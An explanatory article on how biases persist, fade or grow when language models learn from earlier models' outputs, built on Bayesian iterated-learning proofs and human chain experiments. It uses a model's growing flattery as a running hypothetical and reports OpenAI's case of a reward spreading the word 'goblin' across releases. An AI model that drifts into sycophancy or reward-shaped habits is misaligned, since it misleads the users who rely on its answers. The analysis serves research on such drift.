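# How model biases grow when models are trained on earlier models' outputs

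## What it means for models to learn from earlier models

In iterated learning, each learner learns from the output of a previous learner and then produces data for the next. The standard example is human language, which children learn from adults who learned it the same way. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are now another example, because developers train them on very large amounts of text, and earlier language models wrote a growing share of it. Each model in such a chain is one generation.

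Suppose a model is slightly biased towards flattery. When users ask it for comments on a draft, it opens with a compliment 55% of the time, compared with 50% for the people who wrote its original training text. Its developer then trains a successor on a hundred thousand of these replies. The successor may also open with a compliment 55% of the time. The rate may instead rise to 70%, then to 90% in the next model, until nearly every reply starts with praise. Or the bias may fade. The outcome depends on how each successor learns from its training data and on what happens to the data between one model and the next.

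### How outputs become training data

The most direct way for a model to learn from an earlier one is distillation, in which developers deliberately train one model, usually a smaller or weaker one, on the outputs of a stronger one. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the leading laboratories routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions for customers. Anthropic also accuses three other companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract more than 16 million exchanges from Claude to improve their own models. This is one party's allegation, and the figure counts the exchanges taken, not those that ended up in a training set, but it gives some idea of the scale on which one company's model might shape another's.

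Developers also have models write or rewrite text solely for training, which they call synthetic data. Arcee AI's Trinity Large went through pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, on 17 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). In *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026) report more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for that stage, about 6.5 trillion of them rephrased web text. Rephrasing keeps much of the original author's content but lets a model choose the wording, so one would expect it to pass on habits of style more easily than opinions. The models in *It's All Training* (2026) are an extreme case, since they are pretrained only on synthetic text, with 50,000 Wikipedia articles as the seed.

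Other outputs enter training sets unintentionally, because people publish them on the web and developers collect web pages for training. For *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran detectors of machine-written text on 5.1 million pages sampled from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and corrected statistically for the detectors' mistakes. They estimate that in August 2026 about 24 per cent of pages contained text that a language model had written or edited (95 per cent credible interval 22.9 to 24.4). The share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 a year in the two years before. These figures count pages that a person wrote and a model polished as well as pages that a model wrote outright. Developers also select which pages they train on. The share was 11.6 per cent on the most central domains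 of the web's link network and 27.5 per cent on the least central, so a developer who prefers well-linked sites will collect a good deal less of this text than the overall figure suggests.

Models can also learn from earlier models through preference training. A model produces several candidate answers, a person or another model judges which is better, and training makes answers of the favoured kind more likely. Earlier models take part by writing the candidates or ranking them. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson et al., 2026) notes that almost all developers now include such a stage.

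OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how one verbal habit spread through training. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175 per cent more frequent in ChatGPT's answers, and "gremlin" 52 per cent. The company traced the habit to a reward it had designed to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, which users could select. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets it audited, this reward tended to score answers with the creature words above answers to the same problem without them. Nerdy answers made up 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but contained two thirds of its uses of "goblin". During training, however, the words increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy instruction as in samples with it. Many examples containing "goblin" also turned up in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 (fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller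 set of examples). GPT-5.5 used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality.

A small bias did grow over several releases of a widely used product, but a reward started it. Rewarding is one form of selection step, which is any filtering, ranking or rewarding of outputs before the next generation learns from them. OpenAI gives no estimate of how much recycling answers added by itself, so this case does not show whether copying without selection would have made goblins appear more often.

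### One generation, step by step

A description of the loop that fits all of these routes, at least roughly, comes from Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*. A learner receives some data, d₀. From the data it forms a hypothesis, h₁, which is one candidate account of what produced them: a language, a rule, a style of answering. It then uses h₁ to produce new data, d₁. These go to the next learner, which forms h₂, and so on:

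d₀ → h₁ → d₁ → h₂ → d₂ → …

Each learner in the chain uses two procedures. The learning algorithm assigns a probability to each hypothesis given the data, and the production algorithm assigns a probability to each possible set of data given a hypothesis. The second learner never has access to the first learner's hypothesis, h₁, only to a finite sample of the data the first learner produced from it.

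Biases can enter when the training data fit more than one hypothesis. Suppose 55 of 100 replies open with a compliment. They fit the hypothesis "compliment every other draft", but they also fit "compliment the good drafts" and many others. The data don't determine which one the learner adopts. Whatever makes it favour some hypotheses over others is its inductive bias. The term is neutral, since a learner without any inductive bias could not generalise at all.

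A language model's hypothesis is implicit in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, or in how the model responds to the examples in its prompt. *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024), which applies the loop to language models, gives the level of conciseness and a writer's fondness for rhyme as examples of such hypotheses.

Roe and colleagues' experiments show how one turn of the loop can work in practice. They first fine-tune a model on examples of some trait, such as superstitious optimism, which they can then follow through later generations. This is called a seeded trait. The model then answers a set of questions about work, health and everyday decisions. The researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on those answers, have the copy answer questions too, and repeat. In this setup, called reinitialised training, every generation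 starts from the same original model, so only data pass along the chain, as in Griffiths and Kalish's scheme. In continual training, each generation instead inherits its predecessor's weights as well as a sample of its text.

To say anything general about where such a chain leads, one needs a precise account of the learner. Griffiths and Kalish assume that it follows Bayes' rule, the rule of probability theory for revising beliefs in the light of evidence:

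P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d)

Here P(h) is the prior, the probability the learner gives hypothesis h before it has any data, and it represents the learner's inductive bias. P(d | h) is the likelihood, the probability of the data d if h were true. P(h | d) is the posterior, the probability the learner gives h after taking the data into account. P(d) is the probability of the data averaged over all hypotheses, and it only makes the posteriors add up to one.

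A small case, modelled on one that Griffiths and Kalish work through with two languages, shows the rule at work. Let there be just two hypotheses about how an assistant writes. Under the "warm" one it opens with a compliment nine times in ten, and under the "plain" one it does so one time in ten. The learner leans slightly towards warm, with a prior of 0.6 against 0.4. Now it gets a single reply, which does open with a compliment. The posterior for warm is

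(0.9 × 0.6) / (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4) = 0.54 / 0.58 ≈ 0.93

If the reply had come without a compliment, the same calculation would have given 0.06 / 0.42, or about 0.14. So one clear piece of contrary evidence is enough to overturn a bias of this size. A weak bias decides the outcome only when the data are inconclusive. For example, if the learner gets one reply of each kind, the likelihoods are equal under both hypotheses, so the posterior is 0.6 again.

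A strong prior has more influence. With a prior of 0.95 for warm, the learner would still put about 0.68 on warm after one reply without a compliment, and would favor the other hypothesis only after a second. For this reason, Griffiths and Kalish prefer to interpret the prior as the amount of evidence a learner needs before it adopts a hypothesis, rather than as a belief held in advance. The prior need not be innate. It includes everything that affects how easily the learner arrives at a given hypothesis. For a language model in a fine-tuning chain, this must include the network's design, the training procedure, and everything the starting model absorbed in pretraining, including text written by earlier models.

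Bayes' rule gives a learner a posterior probability for each hypothesis, but the learner must still choose one hypothesis to produce data from. Under posterior sampling, it picks a hypothesis at random with probability equal to its posterior, so if the posterior for warm is 0.6, it picks warm six times in ten on average. Under maximum a posteriori (MAP) choice, it picks the hypothesis with the highest posterior, which here is warm every time. Over many generations, chains of samplers settle at their prior, while chains of MAP learners can come to favor a hypothesis much more strongly than the prior does.

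### Two meanings of amplification

Some work measures amplification against an earlier model rather than against the prior. Roe and colleagues compare each generation with the seeded model that starts the chain. A judge model scores every answer for the trait on a scale up to 100, and they call it amplification if any generation from the fourth onwards scores at least 15 points above the seeded model. OpenAI's goblin counts also use an earlier model as the baseline, comparing each release with the one before it.

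The literature on language evolution mostly measures amplification against a different baseline, the learners' own prior. Kirby (2017), in *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*, reviews a model in which simulated learners prefer regular word forms to irregular ones. After many generations, their languages are far more regular than one would expect from that preference. Kirby describes this as the chain amplifying the learners' bias, regardless of how regular the first language was.

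Comparing a trait with its level in the first model can give the opposite result from comparing it with the learners' prior. For example, learners might have a prior of 0.6 for the warm style. If a chain starts with a model trained to be warm 90 per cent of the time and settles at 75 per cent, warmth has decayed relative to the first model but grown relative to the prior. If another chain starts at 20 per cent and settles at 60, warmth has tripled. That clearly counts as amplification by Roe and colleagues' kind of measure, but the learners have only returned to their prior. Two papers can therefore report "amplification" and "no amplification" without disagreeing.

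The right baseline depends on the purpose of the comparison. A developer worried that a harmful trait will get worse from one release to the next needs to compare the new model with the earlier one, which is easier because both can be given the same questions. Predicting where a long chain of models will end requires the prior, which nobody can read from a language model's weights. The original model's behaviour before any seeding could serve as a rough substitute, but it only shows what the model does without new data, not how much new data it would take to change that behaviour.

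### Where the theory comes from

The idea came from research into why human language is compositional. We can understand a phrase like "cyan pentagon" the first time we hear it because its meaning follows from the meanings of its parts. One possible explanation was that natural selection had built this property into the brain. In the late 1990s, Kirby and several other researchers used computer simulations to explore whether it could instead emerge as language passes from one learner to the next. Simulated agents learned to pair signals with meanings from a sample of other agents' signals, then produced signals for the next agents to learn from. The pairings were random at first but became compositional over the generations, even though this didn't benefit any agent. Because each agent learned from only a sample, an arbitrary pairing was lost as soon as one learner didn't encounter it, but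 a learner could reconstruct a regular pairing from other examples.

Sceptics could object that the programmers had built compositionality into the learning algorithms. One simulation used a neural network and the next a grammar-building program, so it was hard to tell what had been built into each. The Bayesian version of 2007 met this objection by making the learner's bias explicit as a prior, which the modeller can vary to see how it affects the chain.

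In a later laboratory study that Kirby describes, each participant redrew an abstract picture drawn by the previous participant. The pictures became steadily simpler when participants drew from memory, but stayed as complex when they could see the picture they were copying. Kirby suggests that the tendency towards simplicity may be too weak to detect in any one copy and still add up along the chain.

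Ren and colleagues applied the framework to language models in 2024. They added a phase between learning and producing in which feedback or filtering rules out some hypotheses, and they argue that this scheme at least partly describes a family of methods by which models learn from their own outputs. They conclude that if all generations share a prior, its bias will grow with each generation unless the filtering excludes it. They acknowledge that not all practical methods meet these assumptions. A clear exception is a strong model learning from a weaker model of a different kind. Their experiments also passed data between generations as examples in the prompt, without updating the weights. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) uses fine-tuning instead and connects the theory to model collapse, the loss of diversity and quality when models train repeatedly on model-generated data. In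 its experiments, compositionality did not simply rise from generation to generation, as it would have under steady amplification.

Roe and colleagues found that most seeded traits held steady or faded, whereas Ren and colleagues predict inevitable growth. The two differ partly because Ren and colleagues measure growth against the prior. Their proof also assumes that every learner settles on its most probable hypothesis, and the mathematics gives a different result for learners that sample a hypothesis instead.

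## Learners that sample return to their prior

Griffiths and Kalish proved that as a chain of learners that sample from their posterior grows longer, the probability that a learner picks a given hypothesis converges to that hypothesis's prior probability. This limit does not depend on the starting data or, with rare exceptions, on how much data each learner passes on. They studied this kind of learner because people in laboratory tasks often match probabilities, picking an option about as often as it has proved right, even though they would do better by always picking the likelier one.

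### Why the prior reproduces itself

Each learner sees only its predecessor's output, so its hypothesis depends on the predecessor's hypothesis and on nothing further back. A sequence with this property is a Markov chain. To describe one, it is enough to give the probability that a learner adopts hypothesis i when its predecessor held hypothesis j, for every pair of i and j. The predecessor might have produced many different sets of data, so the calculation adds up over all of them:

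P(hₙ = i | hₙ₋₁ = j) = Σ P(i | d) × P(d | j), summed over all possible data d

In the earlier example of the warm and plain assistants, each learner now has a prior of 0.6 for warm and sees a single reply from its predecessor. A warm predecessor opens with a compliment nine times in ten. The learner picks warm with probability 0.93 if it sees a compliment and 0.14 if it doesn't. The learner after a warm predecessor is therefore warm with probability 0.9 × 0.93 + 0.1 × 0.14, or about 0.85. The same calculation for a plain predecessor gives 0.22.

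A stationary distribution is a spread of hypotheses that passes through this step unchanged, and the proof that the prior has this property takes only a few lines. Suppose that the hypotheses in one generation follow the prior. The probability that a learner in that generation produces data d is then Σ P(d | j) × P(j), summed over the hypotheses. This is P(d), the same quantity that appears at the bottom of Bayes' rule. The next learner samples from its posterior, so the probability that it adopts hypothesis i is

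Σ P(i | d) × P(d) = Σ [P(d | i) × P(i) / P(d)] × P(d) = P(i) × Σ P(d | i) = P(i)

P(d) cancels, and the last sum over the data equals 1 because the predecessor must produce something.

Here is the same calculation in whole numbers for 100 assistants, 60 warm and 40 plain. The warm ones produce 54 replies with a compliment and the plain ones produce 4, so 58 replies contain a compliment and 42 don't. Of the 58 learners who see a compliment, 54 (93 per cent) become warm. Of the 42 who don't, 6 (14 per cent) become warm. The next generation therefore also has 60 warm assistants.

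Griffiths and Kalish also give an informal reason for this convergence. The data that start the chain are a single piece of information and directly affect only the next few learners, whereas the prior enters again at every generation. The probability of each hypothesis converges, but a single chain keeps switching between warm and plain. In the long run, it spends 60 per cent of its generations warm.

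The proof also covers learners that predict by averaging over all hypotheses, weighted by the posterior, rather than committing to one. The data they produce follow the same Markov chain. After many generations, those data look like the output of a learner that sampled a hypothesis from the prior without seeing any data.

A chain of learners that sample their hypotheses carries out Gibbs sampling, a method statisticians already used to draw values from a distribution over several variables when drawing from it directly is too hard. Gibbs sampling starts from arbitrary values and redraws each variable in turn, given the current values of the others. After enough rounds, the results behave like draws from the full distribution. In the chain, the two variables are data and hypothesis, with the joint distribution P(d | h) × P(h). Each learner redraws the hypothesis given the data when it learns,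 and redraws the data given the hypothesis when it produces output. What statisticians have proved about Gibbs sampling therefore applies to the chain, including that the distance from the final distribution shrinks geometrically.

Because of this link, psychologists can also use chains to measure people's priors. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) describes the method as widely used, and *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) applies it to language models.

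### What the proof assumes

P(d) cancels only if learners are right about how their predecessors produce data. Each learner calculates the P(d) it divides by from its own assumptions, but the actual frequency of the data depends on how its predecessors behave. Suppose plain assistants open with a compliment three times in ten, but every learner still assumes one in ten. Learners will mistake many plain predecessors for warm ones, and the probability of a warm assistant will settle at about 0.72, even though the prior is still 0.6. A filter between generations could create such a mismatch if it removed some of the replies without compliments and learners didn't account for it.

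The result also requires all learners to have the same prior. *Model 16*, a tutorial on simulating cultural evolution, recreates a case from Navarro and colleagues (2018) in which the priors differ. Each learner sees ten uses of a grammatical feature that has two forms. Half the learners lean weakly towards the first form, and the other half lean strongly towards the second. After 20 generations, the chains match neither group's prior nor the average of the two. Under the average prior, the first form would make up about 38 per cent of uses, but its long-run average in the chain is about 27 per cent. Learners with a strong prior are less influenced by what they see, so they shift the chain further towards their prior.

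The remaining condition is that the chain can get from any hypothesis to any other and does not cycle through them with a fixed period. If two hypotheses each produce data that rule out the other, every learner adopts its predecessor's hypothesis, and the chain never leaves the one it started with.

### Two languages and the speed of return

Griffiths and Kalish consider two languages, each with a single word, "gavagai", which speakers say in response to some objects and not to others. A learner sees one object and notes whether the speaker says the word. The first language has prior probability α, which is more than one half. The languages agree on a share s of the objects a learner might see, so those objects don't help the learner tell the languages apart. Speakers make mistakes with probability ε.

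A speaker of the second language has a successor who speaks the first with probability α × k. A switch in the other direction has probability (1 − α) × k. The factor k is the same in both:

k = s + (1 − s) × ε(1 − ε) × [1/(α + ε − 2αε) + 1/(1 − α − ε + 2αε)]

In the long run, switches in the two directions must balance. If x is the long-run probability of the first language, then x(1 − α)k = (1 − x)αk. As long as k is above zero, it cancels, leaving x = α. The overlap between the languages and the rate of mistakes therefore do not affect the long-run probability.

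The values of s and ε affect how quickly the probability of the first language approaches α. Each learner behaves as if, with probability k, it ignored its predecessor and drew a language from the prior, and otherwise copied its predecessor's language. The gap between the probability of the first language and α is therefore multiplied by 1 − k in each generation. With α = 0.6, s = 0.5 and ε = 0.05, k is about 0.60, mainly because half the objects carry no information, so the gap is multiplied by about 0.40. If the first learner speaks the second language, the probability of the first language in the next four generations is 0.36, 0.50, 0.56 and 0.58. If the first learner speaks the first language, the probabilities are 0.76, 0.66, 0.63 and 0.61.

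More informative data make the return slower. If speakers make one mistake in a thousand instead of one in twenty, the gap shrinks to 0.50 of its size each generation. If the languages also agree on just 1 per cent of objects, it shrinks to 0.986 of its size, and halving it takes about 49 generations. Someone who followed that chain for ten generations would see the gap close by 13 per cent and might well conclude that the learners were copying faithfully and had negligible bias, even though the chain would still end at 0.6. k reaches zero only when the languages never agree and nobody makes mistakes, and then the first learner's language lasts for ever.

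A chain can also avoid returning to the prior if the data keep improving. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016) studies Bayesian learners who each fit a linear relationship to their predecessor's data. It proves that a suitable sequence of sample sizes will, with high probability, keep later learners' expected estimates close to the first learner's. The samples must keep growing because, at any fixed size, the learners lose a similar share of the original signal each time.

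### How a weak bias can have a strong effect

In the gavagai example, the prior favours one language over the other. A learner might instead have no preference between two forms and only expect people to stick to one of them. Reali and Griffiths (2009), in *The evolution of frequency distributions*, model this kind of expectation. A hypothesis is now a number θ between 0 and 1, the probability of using the first of two forms. The prior is a Beta distribution, a family of curves on that interval whose shape depends on two parameters. Here both equal a, and the density is proportional to

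θ^(a − 1) × (1 − θ)^(a − 1)

When a = 1, the curve is flat, so the learner starts out treating every rate of use as equally likely. When a is above 1, the curve peaks in the middle, and the learner expects a mixture of the two forms. When a is below 1, the curve is U-shaped, and the learner expects one form to be used nearly always.

After the learner sees the first form x times in N, its posterior is another Beta distribution, with parameters x + a and N − x + a. So the prior works like a few imaginary observations added to the real ones, and the learner's average estimate of θ is (x + a)/(N + 2a).

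Smith, Perfors and colleagues (2017), in *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation*, use this model with a = 0.26 for learners of an invented plural marker. (They cite Reali and Griffiths for this value, but Reali and Griffiths report 0.026, a stronger expectation of uniform usage.) Their first learner sees one of two markers 4 times in 6, a rate of 0.67, and its average estimate of that rate is 4.26/6.52, or 0.65. This looks like faithful copying, and the small error is towards an equal mixture, so the average hides the learner's expectation of uniform usage.

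A chain of these learners nevertheless ends in nearly uniform usage. The first learner samples a value of θ from a fairly wide posterior and then produces six markers. All six are the same with probability 0.18, and the next learner, trained on them, then produces another uniform set with probability 0.83. Chains enter uniform usage much more easily than they leave it, so it becomes more common over time. In the long run, about 62 per cent of learners use one marker six times out of six, and a further 18 per cent use one marker five times out of six.

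A learner who had seen no data and drew θ directly from the Beta(0.26, 0.26) prior would produce uniform sets just as often, so the chain adds no bias beyond the prior. The prior is weak only in that data easily outweigh it, since its two parameters add up to about half an imaginary observation, against six real ones. But it favours extreme values of θ, with most of its probability close to 0 or 1. In a single learner, this is hard to see because the data outweigh the prior. Over a long chain of samplers, usage takes on the shape of the prior, and the prior's weakness affects only how fast this happens.

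The choice of measure can also hide the change. *Model 16* includes simulations of 10,000 chains for each of three priors, with a = 0.1, 1 and 5. Each chain has 20 learners and starts from data with five uses of each form. After one generation, the results for the three priors look much alike, clustered around the middle. By the end, the chains with a = 0.1 have gone to the extremes, those with a = 1 have spread out evenly, and those with a = 5 have stayed in the middle. But the average use of the first form is about five in ten for every prior, because each form took over in about half of the chains that became uniform.

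### Chains of people

Reali and Griffiths tested the model on students at Berkeley. In a first experiment without chains, 30 people learned names for six objects. Each object appeared ten times, each time with one of two made-up words, in splits ranging from 10–0 to 5–5. Participants then chose a name for each object ten times. When the rarer word had appeared 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 times, they chose it on average 0.3, 0.9, 1.6, 3.6, 4.7 and 5 times, respectively. They seemed to match the frequencies they had seen, and only six of the 30 gave each object only one name.

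The second experiment used the same task with 50 new participants in ten chains of five. One person's choices set how often the next person saw each word. The experimenters did not tell participants this, and they reassigned the words and objects each time, so only the proportions passed along the chain. The proportions moved quickly towards 0% or 100%, and by the fourth person in each chain every object had one name.

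Even if learners have no bias, chains can lose variation through drift, which is random change in how common something is when only a finite sample is passed on. If each person made ten random draws from the proportions they saw, some chains would lose one of the words by chance and could never get it back. But drift is too slow to explain the result, because with drift alone, at least 65 per cent of the chains that began with an even split should still have had both words at the fourth person.

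Reali and Griffiths estimated a = 0.026 from these data, and sampling fitted better than the version of the model in which learners always take the single best estimate. But the chains became uniform faster than the fitted model predicts. Under that model, at least 45 per cent of the evenly split chains should still have been mixed at that point. A likely reason is that participants had different priors. A fifth of those in the first experiment used one name for everything they saw, and one such person is enough to make a chain uniform, since the next person sees no trace of the other word. If priors did differ, the estimate of 0.026 averages over people with quite different expectations.

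A third experiment checked whether chains of this design always end in uniformity. Another 50 people, again in ten chains of five, watched ten coin flips and predicted the next ten. The first person in each chain saw a nine-to-one split, which the experimenter arranged by secretly swapping in a two-headed or two-tailed coin. In nine of the ten chains, predictions moved back towards an even split. The best estimate of a was 4.38, which gives a prior that peaks at an even split, as expected from people used to fair coins. This is better evidence for the theory than the naming experiment, because the researchers knew roughly what the prior should be before they ran the chains.

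The tenth chain went the other way. Its first member saw nine tails and one head and predicted ten tails, and the people after that also predicted lopsided results. Reali and Griffiths could account for this chain with a two-part prior that puts 95 per cent of its weight on coins that are almost exactly fair and 5 per cent on coins that may be heavily biased. This prior fitted all ten chains significantly better than the simple one. A chain can therefore end far from most of the others and still follow the same prior, if that prior gives some weight to unusual outcomes.

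*Eliminating unpredictable variation through iterated learning* (Smith and Wonnacott, 2010) used a task closer to language learning. Its 65 participants, all English-speaking students at Northumbria University, learned to describe pictures of one or two moving animals with sentences such as "glim cow fip", which means that the cows move. The plural marker was either "fip" or "tay". In the original language, one marker was three times as common as the other with each of the four nouns, so nothing in the sentence predicted which would appear. Ten chains of five people passed the language on, and the other 15 people learned the original language on their own.

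The 25 people who learned the original language directly kept close to its proportions. On average, they used the more common marker 0.84 fewer times than the 12 out of 16 that exact matching would require, a difference that was not statistically significant. The average proportion did not change significantly along the chains either, but individual chains diverged. By the end, the marker that had been more common at first was used at or near 100, 75, 50, 25 or 0 per cent of the time, depending on the chain. The choice of marker also became steadily more predictable, and nine of the ten chains ended with no unpredictable variation. Three of these had only one marker left. The other six kept both, but each noun always took the same one, for instance "fip" for cows and pigs and "tay" for rabbits and giraffes.

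Smith and Wonnacott suggest that the two studies ended differently because their own participants could attach the markers to nouns, whereas Reali and Griffiths showed each object and its name with no further context. The Beta model produces the same pattern if learners estimate a separate θ for each noun, as Smith and colleagues assume. Each noun then drifts independently towards a single marker, which can differ between nouns. According to Smith and colleagues, this starts when the first learner in a chain happens to use "fip" a little too often with one animal and "tay" with another, and the next learner exaggerates these accidental differences.

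Smith and colleagues repeated the experiment in Edinburgh with 50 people in ten chains, using three nouns and a two-to-one split. Predictability again increased along the chains. They also ran chains with two people in each generation, and predictability increased more slowly in those.

Five generations are too few to show where any of these chains would have settled. The naming and plural tasks also have no separate measurement of the participants' prior to compare with the outcome, since the chains are themselves the evidence for it. The experiments do show that a tendency too small to notice in one person can reshape a language within a handful of learners. They give less support to the exact claim that usage stops at the prior, which still rests mostly on the proof.

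### Traits above and below the prior

For sampling learners, the proof implies that a trait must decay if it starts above its prior level and grow if it starts below. The Beta model gives the rate. Suppose that successive assistants share a prior under which they open with a compliment 60 per cent of the time on average, and that this prior counts as much as 1,000 replies of training data. An experimenter trains the first assistant to do so 90 per cent of the time. If each successor learns from 1,000 replies, the gap halves with each generation, so the expected rate falls to 75 per cent, then to 67.5. If each learns from 100,000 replies, the expected rate falls only to 89.7 per cent in the next generation, and the gap takes about 70 generations to halve.

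When learners sample, a trait can therefore decay toward the prior too slowly to see in an experiment of ordinary length. Roe and colleagues commonly found both traits that held steady and traits that faded. Learners that sample would produce both results if seeding had pushed the first models above the prior. Learners that copy with a little loss would also produce both, so the results do not distinguish between the two kinds of learner.

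*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* takes the 2007 theorem to show that repeated self-training "monotonically amplifies prior biases". For learners that sample, this is true only if the chain starts with less of the trait than the prior would give it, and the trait stops growing when it reaches the prior. The probability of each hypothesis also need not change steadily. A chain that starts at extreme flattery may pass through moderate flattery on the way down, so moderate flattery can exceed its prior probability for some generations. A trait can stay above its prior level only if one of the theorem's assumptions fails, for instance because learners always choose the most probable hypothesis.

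## Learners that pick the most probable hypothesis exaggerate it

Suppose the learners in the gavagai example always adopt the language with the higher posterior probability (MAP learners) instead of sampling. The favoured language has prior probability α = 0.6, the two languages agree on a share s = 0.5 of the objects, and speakers make mistakes with probability ε = 0.05. In the long run, samplers speak the favoured language 60 per cent of the time, while MAP learners speak it about 95 per cent of the time. If the prior is only 0.51, samplers speak it 51 per cent of the time, but MAP learners still speak it about 95 per cent of the time.

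### How ties settle the outcome

Griffiths and Kalish derive the MAP result from what a single learner can observe. If the languages agree about the object, the speaker's response carries no information and the posterior equals the prior. Since α is above one half, every MAP learner then picks the favoured language, however slight its advantage. If the languages disagree and the response fits the favoured language, the learner picks it again. The learner adopts the other language only when the response fits that one and the evidence outweighs the prior:

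(1 − ε)(1 − α) > εα, which simplifies to ε < 1 − α

Assume for now that this condition holds. A speaker of the favoured language then has a successor who speaks the other one only if the object is informative and the speaker makes a mistake. That has probability (1 − s)ε. A speaker of the other language has a successor who switches to the favoured one if the object is uninformative, or if it is informative and the speaker makes a mistake. That has probability s + (1 − s)ε. In the long run the switches must balance. If x is the long-run probability of the favoured language, then

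x × (1 − s)ε = (1 − x) × [s + (1 − s)ε]

x = (s + (1 − s)ε) / (s + 2(1 − s)ε)

With s = 0.5 and ε = 0.05, a learner leaves the favoured language with probability 0.025 and returns to it with probability 0.525. So x = 0.525/(0.525 + 0.025), or about 0.95.

The formula doesn't contain α because MAP learners use the prior to choose between languages that fit the data equally well, and a prior of 0.51 settles that choice just as reliably as a prior of 0.6. With a prior of 0.6, 60 per cent of samplers adopt the favoured language after an uninformative object and 40 per cent adopt the other, so these objects move a chain of samplers in both directions but move a chain of MAP learners only towards the favoured language.

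The MAP chain approaches its long-run value slightly more slowly than the samplers do, with its distance from that value shrinking to 0.45 of its size in each generation, compared with 0.40 for the samplers. If the first MAP learner speaks the other language, the probability that the learner speaks the favoured one is 0.53, 0.76, 0.87 and 0.92 in the next four generations.

In the example of the warm and plain assistants, doubling a MAP learner's evidence makes the chain much more lopsided, because it makes ties possible. The prior for warm is 0.6, and each assistant replies in its own style nine times in ten. If the learner sees one reply, it always adopts that reply's style. Each assistant then has a successor of the other style one time in ten, so the chain spends half its time in each style. If the learner sees two replies and they disagree, it always picks warm, which has the higher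 prior. A plain assistant now has a warm successor with probability 0.19, while a warm assistant has a plain one with probability 0.01, so the chain is warm 95 per cent of the time.

### When the preference disappears or takes over

If the two languages disagree about every object, s is zero and the formula gives x = ε/(2ε), or one half. Every observation is then informative, so the prior never breaks a tie. The favoured language is spoken less often than it would be among samplers, who would still speak it 60 per cent of the time.

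MAP learners can therefore understate a bias as well as exaggerate it. Suppose the prior is 0.9, the languages agree on a tenth of the objects, and speakers make one mistake in twenty. The chain then settles at 0.76. It settles above the prior only if ties are common enough relative to mistakes, and this condition is harder to meet when the prior is strong.

More mistakes usually lower the favoured language's long-run share, because its own speakers more often produce evidence for the other language. With s = 0.5 and a prior of 0.6, the share falls from 95 per cent to 78 per cent as ε rises from 0.05 to 0.39. Once ε exceeds 0.4, which is 1 − α, the share jumps to 100 per cent, because a single response is too unreliable to outweigh the prior and every learner adopts the favoured language whatever it observes. The strength of the prior sets the level of noise at which the jump occurs. With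 ε at 0.05, every prior between 0.5 and 0.95 gives the same share of 95 per cent, and any stronger prior gives 100 per cent.

The favoured language also takes over completely when speakers never make mistakes, provided the two languages agree on some objects. Its speakers never produce evidence against it, but speakers of the other language eventually produce an example that fits both languages, and the learner then picks the favoured one.

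### A noisy search for the prior's peak

Griffiths and Kalish also found a statistical counterpart for the MAP chain in the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which fits a model when some of the relevant quantities are missing. For example, a statistician may know the positions of many points from several clusters but not which cluster each point belongs to. The algorithm starts with a guess about the clusters and calculates the probability that each point belongs to each one. It then adjusts its description of the clusters to fit those probabilities, and repeats both steps. No round makes the fit worse, and the algorithm normally settles on one answer, though not always the best one.

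Stochastic EM assigns each point to a single cluster, drawn at random according to the current probabilities, and then finds the best description of the clusters given that assignment. The random draws help it escape from poor answers, but they also keep it from settling on a single answer. Over many rounds, its answers form a distribution roughly centred on the best one.

In iterated learning, the data passed between generations correspond to the missing quantities. A learner's production is the random draw, and its successor's MAP choice is the maximising step. This kind of process normally maximises the probability of the observations multiplied by the prior, but iterated learning has no fixed observations, so only the prior remains. A chain of samplers draws hypotheses from the prior, whereas a chain of MAP learners moves towards the prior's peak but is repeatedly pushed away from it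 by the randomness of each finite sample.

The Beta model illustrates this. With a = 5, the prior for the rate of use θ peaks at one half. A MAP learner that sees the first form x times in ten estimates θ as (x + 4)/18, so nine uses in ten lead to an estimate of 0.72. Successive estimates move towards one half but keep varying, because ten productions seldom split exactly five and five. The long-run standard deviation of the estimates is 0.10, compared with 0.15 for both samplers and the prior.

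A U-shaped prior has a peak at each end, and the chain can get stuck at either. The plural-marker example had a = 0.26 and six observations per learner. A MAP learner who sees the same marker six times out of six estimates its rate as exactly 1 and never uses the other marker, and neither do the learners after it. Every such chain ends up permanently uniform, whereas chains of samplers with the same prior keep moving in and out of uniform usage.

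Griffiths and Kalish present the link to stochastic EM as a rough guide, since statisticians had no explicit long-run results for sets of separate hypotheses such as languages. The guide can be inaccurate. In the two-language example, when the languages have nothing in common, the chain spends half its time on each, even though the prior has only one peak.

### Regular languages from a slight preference

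The theorem that the amount of data has no long-run effect on samplers puzzled researchers who simulated the evolution of language, because regular languages emerged in their simulations only when each learner saw few examples. In *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language*, Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths (2007) traced the difference to how learners choose a hypothesis. They showed that when learners pick the most probable one (MAP learners), a weak bias can produce a nearly universal property of language.

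*Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, an earlier conference paper by the same researchers, Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths, gives a detailed example. A language has four meanings, and each belongs to one of four classes, much as four verbs might each form the past tense in one of four ways. A language is completely regular if all four meanings belong to the same class, which is true of only four of the 256 possible languages.

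The learners' prior slightly favours regularity. If three verbs follow the same pattern, these learners give the fourth a 30 per cent chance of following it too, compared with 25 per cent for a learner with no bias. Each learner sees m examples. Each example pairs a randomly chosen meaning with its class, but the class is wrong 5 per cent of the time. The learner adopts the language with the highest posterior probability and produces m examples for the next learner.

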